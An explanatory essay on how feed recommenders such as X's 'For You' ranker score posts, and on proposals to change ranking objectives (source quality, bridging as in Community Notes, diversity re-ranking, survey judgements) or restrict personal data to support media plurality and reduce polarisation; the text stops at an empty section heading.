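# Recommender Systems, Media Plurality and Polarisation: Changing What Feeds Reward and Limiting the Data They Use

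## How a feed ranks posts, and what plurality and restricted data mean

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees on a social media feed, a video site, a news app or an online shop. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes recommendation from search, where the person types a query, and from content moderation, which removes items that break a platform's rules. A recommender selects from the items left after moderation, usually without a query. This makes it useful for news, because people cannot search for events they have not heard of.

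Early recommenders relied on ratings. In the mid-1990s, readers of Usenet, then the internet's main discussion forum, could rate posts with a single keystroke using a system called GroupLens, which predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Most people would not rate everything they read, so designers turned to behaviour they could record without asking. Most recommenders now try to predict which items will get the most engagement, according to *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop held by Partnership on AI, a non-profit alliance of companies, universities and civil society groups. Engagement means measurable reactions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. It tracks interest only loosely, since people also click on clickbait headlines that they then find worthless.

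Critics of engagement ranking worry that it narrows the news people see and increases hostility between political camps. They have proposed two remedies. One is to change the ranking objective, the quantity by which a recommender scores and orders items, so that it favours quality, trustworthiness or a range of sources and opinions. The other is to limit the data about users that the recommender learns from or uses. Whether either remedy gives people a wider range of news or makes them less hostile to their opponents depends on how a feed works and on how researchers define and measure "wider" and "less hostile".

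### One refresh of a feed

X, formerly Twitter, offers an unusually detailed public example. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted that an earlier release of its code left unclear how the system weighs content. According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), the company added the working weights of its "For You" feed on 13 August 2026. In a TechCrunch interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, X's vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, said that outsiders could run the ranker themselves. Several Slashdot readers replied that nobody outside X can confirm that the site runs the published code. The release is good evidence of how such a system works, but weaker evidence of what any particular user sees.

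When a person refreshes their feed, the system first gathers candidate posts. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose writer traced the code with the help of AI, reports a few thousand candidates per request and two main sources. One holds recent posts from the accounts the person follows. The other represents the person and the posts as lists of numbers, which it uses to find posts that look promising for that person. In X (2026), a single model ranks posts from followed accounts and strangers together.

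Next, the model estimates about sixty things for each candidate post, including how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link or follow its author, how likely they are to mute, block or report, and how many seconds they will spend looking at it. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system and relies instead on a model adapted from Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI.

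The system then combines the predictions into one number:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + … 

and so on through all sixty terms, with predicted seconds in place of a probability where the term is a duration. In the August code a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and each second of viewing 0.004. A report has a weight of −234. Some users divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, which misreads the formula. The weights multiply the chance that *this reader* will report or like the post, and the formula contains no count of reports or likes already received. Reports are rare, so their probability is tiny, and only a large weight gives it any influence on the total.

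After computing the sum, the system makes several adjustments. Posts whose negative predictions outweigh the positive ones drop to the bottom. One post from a little-known author can move up to around fifteenth place. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. The last adjustment weighs each post's score against its similarity to other posts, so that near-duplicates don't fill the screen. The system then selects fifty posts, drops any that fail a visibility check, and shows thirty-five, with advertisements among them.

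These adjustments are a form of re-ranking, which means changing the order of the items a recommender has chosen and sometimes adding or removing some. Platforms re-rank partly because a formula that scores each post alone cannot balance the whole feed. Partnership on AI gives the example of a news ranker that fills all ten top places with stories about Donald Trump, each engaging and perhaps worth reading. X's variety step partly solves this problem, but dissimilar posts can still all come from the same political side.

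The weights change over time. When Twitter first published a ranking formula, in 2023, a reply had 27 times the weight of a retweet, and a like had half the weight of a retweet, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. A reply therefore had 54 times the weight of a like, compared with ten times in August 2026. The 2023 file changed soon after its release, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, which adds that platforms often adjust such weights. By October 2026, X was working on models that better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

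### Two posts, one weight

A small invented example shows how much can turn on a single weight. Suppose a reader's candidates include two posts about a new tax. One calmly explains who will pay it. The other is a furious attack on the party that proposed it. The model predicts a 20% chance that this reader will like the calm post and a 1% chance of a reply. For the angry post it predicts 4% and 4%. With X's published weights for likes and replies, and every other term left out:

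- calm post: 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15
- angry post: 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.22

The angry post ranks first, although the reader is five times as likely to like the calm one. It would still rank first if a stranger wrote it, because the 75% rule would only reduce its score to 0.165. Cutting the weight of a reply from 5 to 1 reverses the order, with the calm post scoring 0.11 and the angry post 0.06. The two posts tie when a reply weighs about 2.7.

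No term in this formula refers to anger. The angry post ranks higher because the model predicts it will draw replies, and a gentle question predicted to draw as many would gain just as much from a high reply weight. The negative terms can also reverse the result. If the predicted chance of this reader reporting the angry post were one in a thousand, the report term would subtract 0.234 and push the post's score below zero. Finding out how often real feeds lift hostile posts therefore requires auditing them.

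### Objective, training data, input data

The reply weight is part of the ranking objective. A platform could leave it alone and still change the order of the two posts by changing the data behind the predicted probabilities. Training data are the past behaviour and content from which a recommender learns to make predictions. Input data are what the trained recommender receives about a person and an item when it ranks the item. The table shows the effect of changing one of these at a time, again with invented figures.

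| Change | Calm post | Angry post | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.22 | Angry |
| Ranking objective: weight of a reply cut from 5 to 1 | 0.11 | 0.06 | Calm |
| Training data: the most combative users left out, so that the predicted chance of a reply to the angry post falls to 2% | 0.15 | 0.12 | Calm |
| Input data: this reader's record of past replies withheld, so that the same chance falls to an average 1.5% | 0.15 | 0.095 | Calm |

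All three changes favour the calm post here, but the last one does so only because this reader is more likely than average to reply to angry posts. For a reader with only a 0.5% chance of replying to the angry post, withholding their history raises the predicted chance to the average, and the post's score rises from 0.045 to 0.095. Lowering the reply weight moves posts that provoke replies down in everyone's feed, whereas withholding data moves each person's feed towards the average, which may make it better or worse.

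A single product change often involves more than one of these. In July 2026 X began to favour posts by "mutuals", people who follow each other. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, said that data on mutual follows "was missing from the algo" and that replies had come to feel like a battleground with strangers, according to Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, remarked that the fix should not have been necessary. The August code includes such a boost. It adds a piece of input data, whether two people follow each other, and a new weight, so a reply to a mutual's original post counts 20 instead of 5. If a mutual had written the calm post about the tax, it would score 0.30, well above the angry one, so in this case using *more* personal data helps the calmer post. Bier's account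 of the battleground is a company's description of its own product, though, and he offered no measurement of hostility before or after the change.

### Four ways to restrict the data

Proposals to "limit data" cover at least four different things.

The strictest limit is to use no personal data at all. Everyone gets the same list, whether editors pick it, it ranks the day's most-read stories, or it follows some other rule that doesn't depend on who is looking.

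A milder restriction lets the platform use the list of accounts a person follows but forbids it from building a behavioural profile. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to infer a person's interests or traits, and a list of followed accounts requires no inference because the person chose the accounts. The result is usually a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without ranking them by predicted engagement.

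A platform can also keep the profile but base it on less data, using a shorter history (the last month's clicks instead of the last five years') or fewer signals (likes but not viewing time, for example). In X's code, the model combines a person's recent actions with a lasting representation of that person, learned in training. Shortening the history used at the moment of ranking would leave that representation in place, so a rule aimed only at input data could remove less than its drafters expect.

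In the fourth kind of restriction, the platform trains its model without certain signals, content or users, such as angry reactions, posts from unreliable sites or suspected bots. This changes the model's predictions for everyone, including people whose own data the platform still uses in full.

A platform can adopt any of these restrictions without changing its ranking objective. A feed with no personal data can still put the most-commented story at the top, and if the furious post about the tax draws the most comments nationally, everyone will see it first. A platform can also reward trustworthy sources while profiling its users in detail. A chronological feed drops both the profile and the engagement objective, and usually the posts by strangers too. An experiment that swaps a ranked feed for a chronological one therefore cannot show which of these changes produced the result, so it cannot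 isolate the effect of restricting data.

### Plurality and diversity

Media plurality, a concept older than recommender systems, means that the public can access and does use a range of independent news sources and viewpoints, and that no owner or gatekeeper is too powerful. *Media plurality and online news* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, treats plurality as a means to two ends. Citizens should be able to find and consume a wide range of viewpoints from a variety of media organisations, and no single owner or voice should have too much influence over the political process.

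Regulators developed the idea of media plurality for newspapers and broadcasters, whose editors chose which stories to run and which to put on the front page. Online, publishers still choose what to write, but platforms increasingly decide which articles people see. The share of people in Ofcom's surveys who use the internet for news rose from 18% in 2005 to 66% in 2022. A country can have dozens of independent outlets that are easy to reach online and still have a plurality problem if a few feeds control how prominent each one is.

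Exposure diversity, the range of sources, topics or viewpoints that people are shown or that they read, is narrower and easier to count. What people are shown and what they read can differ, since a feed may offer ten outlets to someone who only ever opens one. Diversity of opinion is narrower still. Five outlets that support the same party add to the count of sources without adding a second opinion. A single newspaper with a lively comment section may carry several opinions. To measure diversity of opinion, researchers have to label outlets or articles by their politics, and the findings depend on those labels.

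The level at which variety is counted also matters. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 articles and distinguished between the variety in what one person consumes (individual diversity), the variety of people who consume one item, and the variety across the whole system (aggregate diversity). Individual and aggregate diversity can move in opposite directions, even with only two readers and four outlets.

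| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Outlets per reader | Outlets read by anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A, B | C, D | 2 | 4 |
| After | A, B, C | A, B, C | 3 | 3 |

If a recommender causes the change from the first row to the second, each reader sees a wider range of outlets, so individual diversity rises. Outlet D loses its only reader, so aggregate diversity falls. If A and B lean left and C and D lean right, both readers now see both sides, which neither did before, but a right-leaning outlet may go out of business. Someone worried about filter bubbles (feeds that match a person's existing beliefs) would welcome this change and someone worried about plurality might not, while the opposite change would reverse their reactions.

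Counts of outlets also don't show how attention is divided among them. Partnership on AI cites a review of local news recommendations for Des Moines, Iowa, in which four outlets supplied 85 of the 100 articles ranked in the top five. The review called for more outlets but did not say how many would be enough, and there is no agreed threshold. Whether a study finds "more diversity" may depend on the unit, level and counting method its researchers chose.

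### Polarisation and how researchers measure it

Pappalardo and colleagues note at least twelve definitions of polarisation in the literature. For feeds, the most important distinction is between disagreement and dislike. Policy polarisation means that people's views on issues such as taxation or immigration have moved apart. Affective polarisation is the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and their warmth towards the other. Either can exist without the other. Neighbours who want much the same policies, for example, can still dislike each other because they vote differently. Open argument about policy is an ordinary part of democracy, so most proposals to make feeds less divisive aim to reduce dislike.

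The standard instrument is the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate their warmth towards a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50. The gap can shrink because the person warms to the other side or because they cool towards their own. If their rating of their own party falls from 75 to 70, the gap narrows by five points even though they feel no warmer towards opponents. Good studies report both ratings, and some report only warmth towards the other side.

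To find out whether a feed changes these feelings, researchers randomly assign people to a new feed or the usual one and compare the groups afterwards. They often state the difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual answers spread around their average. If the average gap is 50 points with the usual feed and 48 with the new one, and the standard deviation is 25, the effect is 2 ÷ 25, or 0.08 standard deviations. This would move a person from the middle of the distribution to roughly the 47th percentile. Readers can use this unit to compare studies that asked different questions, but it depends on the sample. The same two points would be 0.05 standard deviations in a population with a standard deviation of 40.

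Effects of this size take large studies to detect. With 200 people in each group, chance alone often produces differences of two or three points, so a real two-point effect would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 10,000 in each group, chance differences shrink to about a third of a point. A small study that finds "no significant effect" may therefore be compatible with no effect, a modest benefit or a modest harm.

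Surveys without random assignment have a more basic weakness, which is that they can show an association but not its cause. Ofcom found that people who mostly get their news from social media feel more antipathy towards those with different political views than people who rely on television and newspapers do. It found no such general pattern for search engines or news aggregators. Social media may make people more hostile, or hostile people may prefer social media, and Ofcom says it does not know precisely what drives the result.

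Random assignment deals with that problem but, as Pappalardo and colleagues point out, creates another, because people on a platform influence each other. If the treated group shares different stories, the comparison group sees some of them, and the measured difference understates or distorts the real effect. An experiment on a few thousand users also cannot show what publishers and politicians would post if the whole platform changed its ranking and they had time to adapt.

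## What the proposed ranking objectives would reward

Critics of engagement ranking need an alternative. Stray and colleagues point out that a rule against promoting false news does not determine which of the remaining stories a recommender should choose. The main proposals would reward the quality of the source, approval from people who usually disagree with each other, variety within the list, or the judgements people give when asked. Each requires someone to decide what to measure, which is partly a political decision.

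### Source quality and trust

The simplest change adds a number for the outlet to each item's score:

score = engagement score + weight × source quality

The two posts about the new tax have engagement scores of 0.15 (calm) and 0.22 (angry). If the calm post links to an outlet rated 90 out of 100 and the angry one to an outlet rated 50, the calm post ranks first when the source score's weight is above 0.175. If both link to the same newspaper, the source score adds the same amount to each and the angry post stays ahead. Because the score rates whole outlets, it can move readers from one outlet to another but cannot favour an outlet's careful reporting over its angry columns.

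Experts can supply the number, as they do at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Its journalists score each site out of 100 on criteria such as editorial responsibility, accountability and financial transparency, and treat 60 as the pass mark. Nieman Lab calls the effort broadly worthwhile but says it cannot capture every edge case. Experts also work slowly, and many people doubt their neutrality. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites survey research in which about 70% of Republicans expected fact-checkers to favour one side.

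Using public ratings avoids relying on a small panel. Wojcik and colleagues also cite research in which crowd workers from both sides of American politics agreed about the quality of news sources, even when they knew their ratings might affect social media feeds. But once ratings do affect feeds, outlets and their supporters have a reason to cheat. Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues (2020), in *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking*, accept that crowds can generally tell good sources from bad ones, but say nobody has yet shown that such ratings can withstand manipulation.

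They propose a different signal, the political variety of an outlet's audience. Place each visitor on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat (1) to strong Republican (7) and calculate the variance:

variance = average of (visitor's position − audience's average position)²

An outlet whose visitors are half strong Democrats and half strong Republicans has a variance of 9. If its visitors are all strong Republicans or all independents, the variance is 0, so the measure rewards a mixed audience rather than a moderate one.

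To test the idea, Bhadani and colleagues combined NewsGuard's scores with the browsing records of 6,890 Americans, collected in seven periods between 2016 and 2019. An outlet's popularity was almost unrelated to its reliability (a correlation of 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Audience variety had a correlation of 0.38 with reliability after the researchers allowed for the audience's average politics. That makes it a useful signal, but it leaves about 86% of the remaining variation in reliability unexplained. The relationship was nearly five times as steep among sites with mostly Republican audiences as among sites with mostly Democratic ones. When the researchers weighted visitors by the number of pages they viewed, the relationship almost disappeared for the Democratic group.

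They then built two recommenders, one using standard collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's interests from the behaviour of similar people, and one that added audience variety to the prediction. The researchers hid some of the sites each person had visited and had both systems rank them. Compared with people's own visits, the standard system put less trustworthy sites at the top, while the modified system put more trustworthy ones there. The improvement was largest for people who visited the least trustworthy sites.

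Accuracy fell slightly, and the drop was statistically significant only for short lists. Short lists matter, though, because people look most at the top of a feed. The test also ranked only sites that each person had already chosen to visit, so it could not show whether someone would open an unfamiliar outlet or how they would react to it.

Ranking by audience variety does not require a panel to judge each outlet, but the evidence that it rewards quality still depends on expert judgement, because Bhadani and colleagues showed that the signal tracks quality by comparing it with NewsGuard's scores. They found no consistent tendency for their system to drop trustworthy left-leaning sites more often than right-leaning ones. However, a careful newspaper that serves one religious or linguistic minority may have a politically narrow audience and lose reach as a result. That would reduce plurality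 in a way that a comparison of left and right does not measure. Someone could also use fake accounts to give a site a mixed audience, or to make a rival's audience look narrow, though Bhadani and colleagues reply that platforms already detect many coordinated fake accounts. A government could instead designate trusted outlets in law, but critics would then ask who decides what the government may designate.

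### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging assesses an item by the people who react to it rather than the outlet that published it. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) define a bridging system as one that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides. They argue that competition for attention has a built-in bias towards division because it rewards politicians, publishers and ordinary users for being inflammatory. Their simplest remedy is to rank by "diverse approval", which puts first the posts that people on both sides of a divide liked. An engagement ranker instead shows a person what similar people liked, regardless of what others thought. They consider it an open question how much engagement a platform would lose by switching to diverse approval.

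X's Community Notes applies this idea at scale, though to notes and not to posts. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. When the scheme began in 2021, under the name Birdwatch, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful" before the public saw it. A large group of like-minded raters could meet that threshold alone. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, replaced the rule with a model that predicts each rating:

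predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The model estimates viewpoints from past ratings, without information about anyone's party, and places each rater and note on a line with zero in the middle. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) calls the two sides of zero "camps". The predicted rating goes up when a rater and a note are in the same camp, because the product of their viewpoints is positive, and goes down when they are in opposite camps. The part of a note's ratings that leniency and viewpoint don't explain counts as its quality, and the note appears publicly if its quality reaches 0.40.

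The model often has a choice of explanations. If everyone in one camp finds a note helpful, the note may be good, or it may simply suit that camp. To choose, the model looks for the values that minimise

sum of squared prediction errors + 0.15 × quality² + 0.03 × viewpoint²

with similar penalties for the other terms. Quality costs five times as much as viewpoint, so the model uses viewpoint wherever it can.

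Suppose six people rate each of four notes. Raters in camp A have a viewpoint of −1 and those in camp B a viewpoint of +1, and for every rater the baseline and leniency add to 0.2. With these values held fixed, the formula gives the following results.

| Note | Camp A | Camp B | Share helpful | Quality | Old rule (84%) | New rule (0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 6 helpful | no ratings | 100% | 0.13 | Shown | Not shown |
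| Evenly split | 3 helpful | 3 unhelpful | 50% | 0.29 | Not shown | Not shown |
| One dissenter | 3 helpful | 2 helpful, 1 unhelpful | 83% | 0.62 | Not shown | Shown |
| Unanimous | 3 helpful | 3 helpful | 100% | 0.78 | Shown | Shown |

The one-sided note has six perfect ratings, each 0.8 above the model's prediction from the raters alone. The model's loss is lowest when it attributes about 0.66 of that gap to the note's viewpoint and only 0.13 to its quality. More high ratings from camp A would hardly raise the quality score, because the model can attribute those to viewpoint too. Viewpoint can't explain the unanimous note's ratings, because any value that raised the prediction for one camp would lower it for the other. The model therefore has to attribute the high ratings to the note's quality.

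The working system is stricter than this example. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that under X's current settings each note starts with the equivalent of about nine extra ratings that pull its score towards zero. The unanimous note would fail with six ratings, scoring 0.32, but pass with ten, scoring 0.42. He also shows that another helpful rating from someone who shares the note's viewpoint can lower its score, even though the system asks people to vote for what they find helpful.

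### What tests of Community Notes have found

Wojcik and colleagues tested the model in surveys of Twitter users who were not contributors. In December 2021 they showed 7,387 people potentially misleading tweets, some with a note and some without. People who saw notes chosen by the new model were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. Democrats rated the new model's notes about three percentage points more helpful than those from the comparison methods, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful. In live tests on Twitter, people who could see notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts that had them.

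These results are good evidence that bridging selects better notes than a simple vote. They are much weaker evidence about its effect on hostility, because the surveys covered tweets and notes, not people's feelings towards the other party. Bridging also did not make the notes equally helpful to both parties. In a second survey, in April 2022, nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

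The change of rule may also have affected the volunteers. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after the switch on 28 February 2022. After the switch, contributors divided less cleanly into two opposing groups, with a measure of that division falling from 0.74 to 0.65, but the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. The researchers suggest that negative interactions rose because new contributors must earn the right to write notes by rating well, and spotting a flaw in a note takes less work than verifying its sources.

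The study had no comparison group, and the platform and its users were changing at the same time, so it cannot show that the new rule caused either shift. Ten independent evaluators judged 160 of the notes and, on average, scored those written after the switch higher, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

The main practical weakness is that cross-camp agreement is scarce and slow. Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the original post, but half of a post's reposts come within about six hours, according to Bertani and colleagues. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had cleared every other test in the main model, and found that a third had ratings favourable enough to pass but too few of them. He proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger than those of several already published notes on every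 measure he tracks. Applied to X's past data, his rule would have added 35,945 notes, which raters judged about as good as those that only X's system published. Manipulation is a further risk. He cites simulations in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted, and research on accounts that feign cross-party agreement to get notes published.

Moving the method from notes to a whole feed would raise further problems. Community Notes raters explicitly judge whether a note is helpful, whereas a like on an ordinary post may express agreement, amusement or loyalty to a friend. The model also needs people from both camps to rate the same items, but a personalised feed may rarely show them the same ones. Only trials on real feeds can show whether bridging works there.

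### Less polarisation or better conflict

Some critics would oppose bridging even if it worked perfectly. *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* (Clyde, 2022) responds to an earlier paper in which Ovadya argued for bridging. Clyde fears that a system built to promote whatever both camps accept will soften public debate too much and silence some views altogether. Climate campaigners, for example, might have to tone down deeply troubling news to be ranked highly. He argues that extremes are sometimes "good and necessary to move society forward."

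Clyde also doubts that a ranker can copy what makes deliberation valuable. In a citizens' assembly, a cross-section of the public spends several days discussing an issue with a moderator and experts, and develops considered opinions. A feed that predicts which posts will bridge a divide does not take its users through that process.

Supporters of depolarisation reply that they want to make conflict more constructive, not to end or suppress it. Stray (2021), in *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*, takes this aim from peacebuilding, where it is called "conflict transformation". In an interview with Hendrix (2021), *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?*, he gave democracy as an example, since people vote instead of fighting. Hendrix suggested that concern about polarisation can distract from racial injustice and the erosion of democracy. Stray largely accepted this but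 answered that a functioning democracy needs both justice and peace, and that peace will not last if the underlying injustices remain. Ovadya and Thorburn adopt the same aim and say that bridging does not mean making everyone believe the same things. *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* adds that there is reason to act early, because perceptions and behaviour change on a large scale long before physical violence begins.

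This answers Clyde's objection to the goal better than his objection to the formula. In the example above, a note that only one camp supports fails whether the other camp ignores it (0.13) or rejects it (0.29). A true account of how the majority treats a minority might produce the same pattern of ratings as a slur against the majority, and the formula has no term to distinguish them. The harm depends on what a low score does. A failed note leaves the original post where it was, but fewer people see a post that fails in a bridging feed, and a protest movement that has not yet persuaded the other side could lose much of its audience.

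Stray's own suggestion avoids some of this difficulty. He would show people civil, well-argued views from the other side, chosen with classifiers like those that platforms already use to detect abuse. An unpopular argument could still reach people if its author put it politely, but people who are angry for good reason would be at a disadvantage.

Clyde's broadest claim is that no single metric can support democracy. If that is true, it also counts against engagement ranking, and he agrees that current recommenders do not serve democratic values. A ranked feed always optimises something, so designers have to decide how much weight to give bridging and what to balance it against. His objection would apply much less to a feed that gave bridging a small weight alongside other terms than to one that ranked by bridging alone.

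### Variety added to relevance

The proposals so far score items one at a time. Diversity re-ranking considers the list as a whole. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) credits the computer scientists Carbonell and Goldstein with a widely used method, maximal marginal relevance, which they devised for ordering documents. The system puts the most relevant item first. It then fills each remaining place with the item that has the highest value of

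λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar item already chosen

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between relevance and variety. In a feed, the reader's predicted interest can stand in for relevance.

Suppose a news app has four articles about the tax and sets λ at 0.5. It ranks Article A first, since A has the highest predicted interest, and then chooses the second article from the other three.

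| Article | Position on the tax | Predicted interest | Similarity to A | Score for second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "New tax will hurt small firms" | Against | 0.90 | – | Already chosen |
| B: the same story from another outlet | Against | 0.85 | 0.90 | −0.025 |
| C: "Tax breaks election promise" | Against | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| D: "New tax will help small firms" | For | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.10 |

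Ranking by interest alone would put B second and give the reader the same story twice. Maximal marginal relevance puts C second instead, which is an improvement, but C is also against the tax. The only article in favour of the tax comes last, behind the duplicate, because it covers the same subject as A in nearly the same words.

Standard similarity measures compare topics or vocabulary, which opponents in an argument share, so these measures can miss the disagreement. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), a study of how AI systems retrieve documents, points out that they can also treat sources on the same side as different because their arguments differ. It concludes that balance between positions needs its own explicit rule. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news recommender, warns that counting publishers would not solve the problem either.

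In *Constructing Political Coordinates*, Earl, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to target opinions directly. Their system estimates each reader's leanings topic by topic and recommends articles read by people with different leanings. Someone who is left-wing on health care and right-wing on guns would get a different kind of challenge on each. They developed the system with simulated readers and acknowledge earlier findings that some people become more polarised when they meet opposing views. Stray gives a similar warning and suggests combining diversity with measures of civility. More varied recommendations may therefore serve plurality without reducing dislike between political opponents.

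### Variety for which kind of democracy

An explicit rule about opinions needs a more specific target than "more diverse". In *Recommenders with a mission*, Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020) derive targets from four theories of democracy. Co-author Natali Helberger, a legal scholar, had earlier applied these theories to news recommenders. The paper says that no theory is inherently better and that each media organisation should choose the one that fits its mission.

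| Theory | What the recommender is for | Balance of opinions | Emotional writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Helping people pursue their own interests | No target | No target |
| Participatory | Equipping people to play an active part in society | In proportion to their prevalence | Moderate |
| Deliberative | Helping people compare and debate opposing views | Equal | Little |
| Critical | Giving a platform to voices that would otherwise go unheard | Inverse, favouring the less common | A lot |

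The researchers propose five measurements for these targets. Calibration compares the recommended articles with the reader's past choices. Fragmentation measures how much the stories shown to different readers differ. This is acceptable under the liberal theory but should be limited under the participatory and deliberative theories. Activation measures emotional intensity, representation measures the balance of opinions, and alternative voices measures the presence of people from minority groups.

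Most of these measurements ignored an article's position in the list. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) took position into account and put all five on a common scale from 0 to 1. An article in first place has a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. If a list has two articles against the tax followed by two in favour, the two against it have 72% of the total weight (1.5 out of 2.083), even though each side has the same number of articles.

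RADio then measures the distance between these weighted shares and the target. If Q is an opinion's share in the list, P its target share and M the average of the two, the distance is the square root of

½ × sum of P log₂(P/M) + ½ × sum of Q log₂(Q/M)

with each sum running over all the opinions. Identical distributions score 0 and those with nothing in common score 1.

If 80% of all available articles oppose the tax and 20% support it, the list with a 72:28 split is 0.08 from the participatory target of 80:20, 0.19 from the deliberative target of 50:50 and 0.45 from the critical target of 20:80. The same list is therefore close to ideal under the participatory theory but badly unbalanced under the critical theory. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) notes that the scores are not inherently good or bad.

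The framework is valuable because editors must state a goal before they can claim to have met it. Its weakness is the labelling it requires. Vrijenhoek and colleagues describe sorting opinions into for, against and neutral as extremely complex, "even for humans". As a stopgap, they suggest counting the political parties an article mentions, but this is a more reliable measure of who is in the news than of what anyone argues. Counting mentions of minority groups has a similar flaw, because an article may mention these groups only to attack them.

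The deliberative target can also create false balance. Suppose that 97 of 100 articles about a vaccine report that it is safe and three say it is dangerous. An equal target would give the three articles half the space, and readers might conclude that experts are evenly divided. A proportional target would avoid that here, but neither target checks whether articles are accurate. If most of the available outlets repeated a falsehood, a proportional target would give it most of the space.

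One reply is to combine objectives, removing unreliable sources first and then balancing opinions among the rest. That helps with the vaccine example but revives the dispute over who decides what is reliable. Another reply is to distinguish questions of fact from questions of value. Evidence can settle whether a vaccine causes a disease, but whether to make vaccination compulsory depends partly on how people weigh liberty against public health, so equal space makes more sense there. Vrijenhoek and colleagues add that a deliberative recommender need not fit every opinion into every list, so long as its recommendations are balanced overall. This gives editors more freedom, although a reader who sees only a few lists may never notice the balance.

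A feed based on the critical theory would be designed around Clyde's worry. The theory holds that demanding calm, reasoned argument can exclude people, so the feed would promote angry or provocative writing by marginalised groups that a bridging ranker or a civility filter might push down. A platform cannot fully satisfy both this aim and the aim of promoting calm, reasoned argument with one formula, so it has to choose between them or at least decide how much weight to give each.

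### What people say when someone asks them

All of these proposals ask a designer to decide what is good for the audience. The last family leaves more of that to the users, but relies on their considered judgements instead of their clicks. A platform could ask a sample of people whether particular posts were worth their time, train a model on the answers, and then predict what everyone else would say:

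score = engagement score + weight × probability that this person would call the post worthwhile

If the model predicts a 60% chance of "yes" for the calm post about the tax and 25% for the angry one, any weight above 0.2 puts the calm post first. The method changes the order only when clicks and judgements differ, as they do when people cannot resist a post they later regret reading. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that engagement is often a fair guide to what people want, so for many posts the order would stay the same.

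Small changes to an interface can also prompt more considered responses. Stray told Hendrix about a study that replaced the "like" button with one marked "respect". People clicked it more often on arguments they disagreed with but thought were sound. A platform could feed such clicks into a bridging model, giving it evidence of respect across camps as well as of shared taste.

The practical weakness of ranking by survey answers is that few people complete surveys. Those who do may differ from those who don't, and some give the answer that makes them look thoughtful. The platform has to predict everyone else's judgements, and the easiest way to do so is from the same behavioural records it uses to predict clicks. Strict limits on personal data would make these personalised predictions harder, so the two proposed remedies for engagement ranking can conflict.

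Considered judgements do not necessarily favour plurality either. A committed partisan may believe, after careful thought, that the party's own newspaper is the only one worth reading, and that choice would be acceptable under the liberal theory. Stray and colleagues point out that recommenders also affect people who never use them, and that serving each individual may not serve society. A platform could respond by asking users broader questions, such as whether a post helped them understand an opponent, but the designer who writes the question then decides part of the answer. Researchers can measure how far people's stated preferences differ from their clicks, and an audit of Twitter has done so.

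## Mathematical models and simulated platforms

The worked examples so far have treated readers' tastes and the supply of posts as fixed. On a real platform, both respond to the ranking. Users change what they click on and whom they follow, writers notice which posts spread, and the recommender learns from all of it. Few researchers can experiment on a whole platform for years, so many build models instead, using equations or simulated users who follow set rules. A model shows what follows from its assumptions, which is sometimes surprising, but only observation can show whether real people behave as it assumes.

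### A tax on uneven exposure

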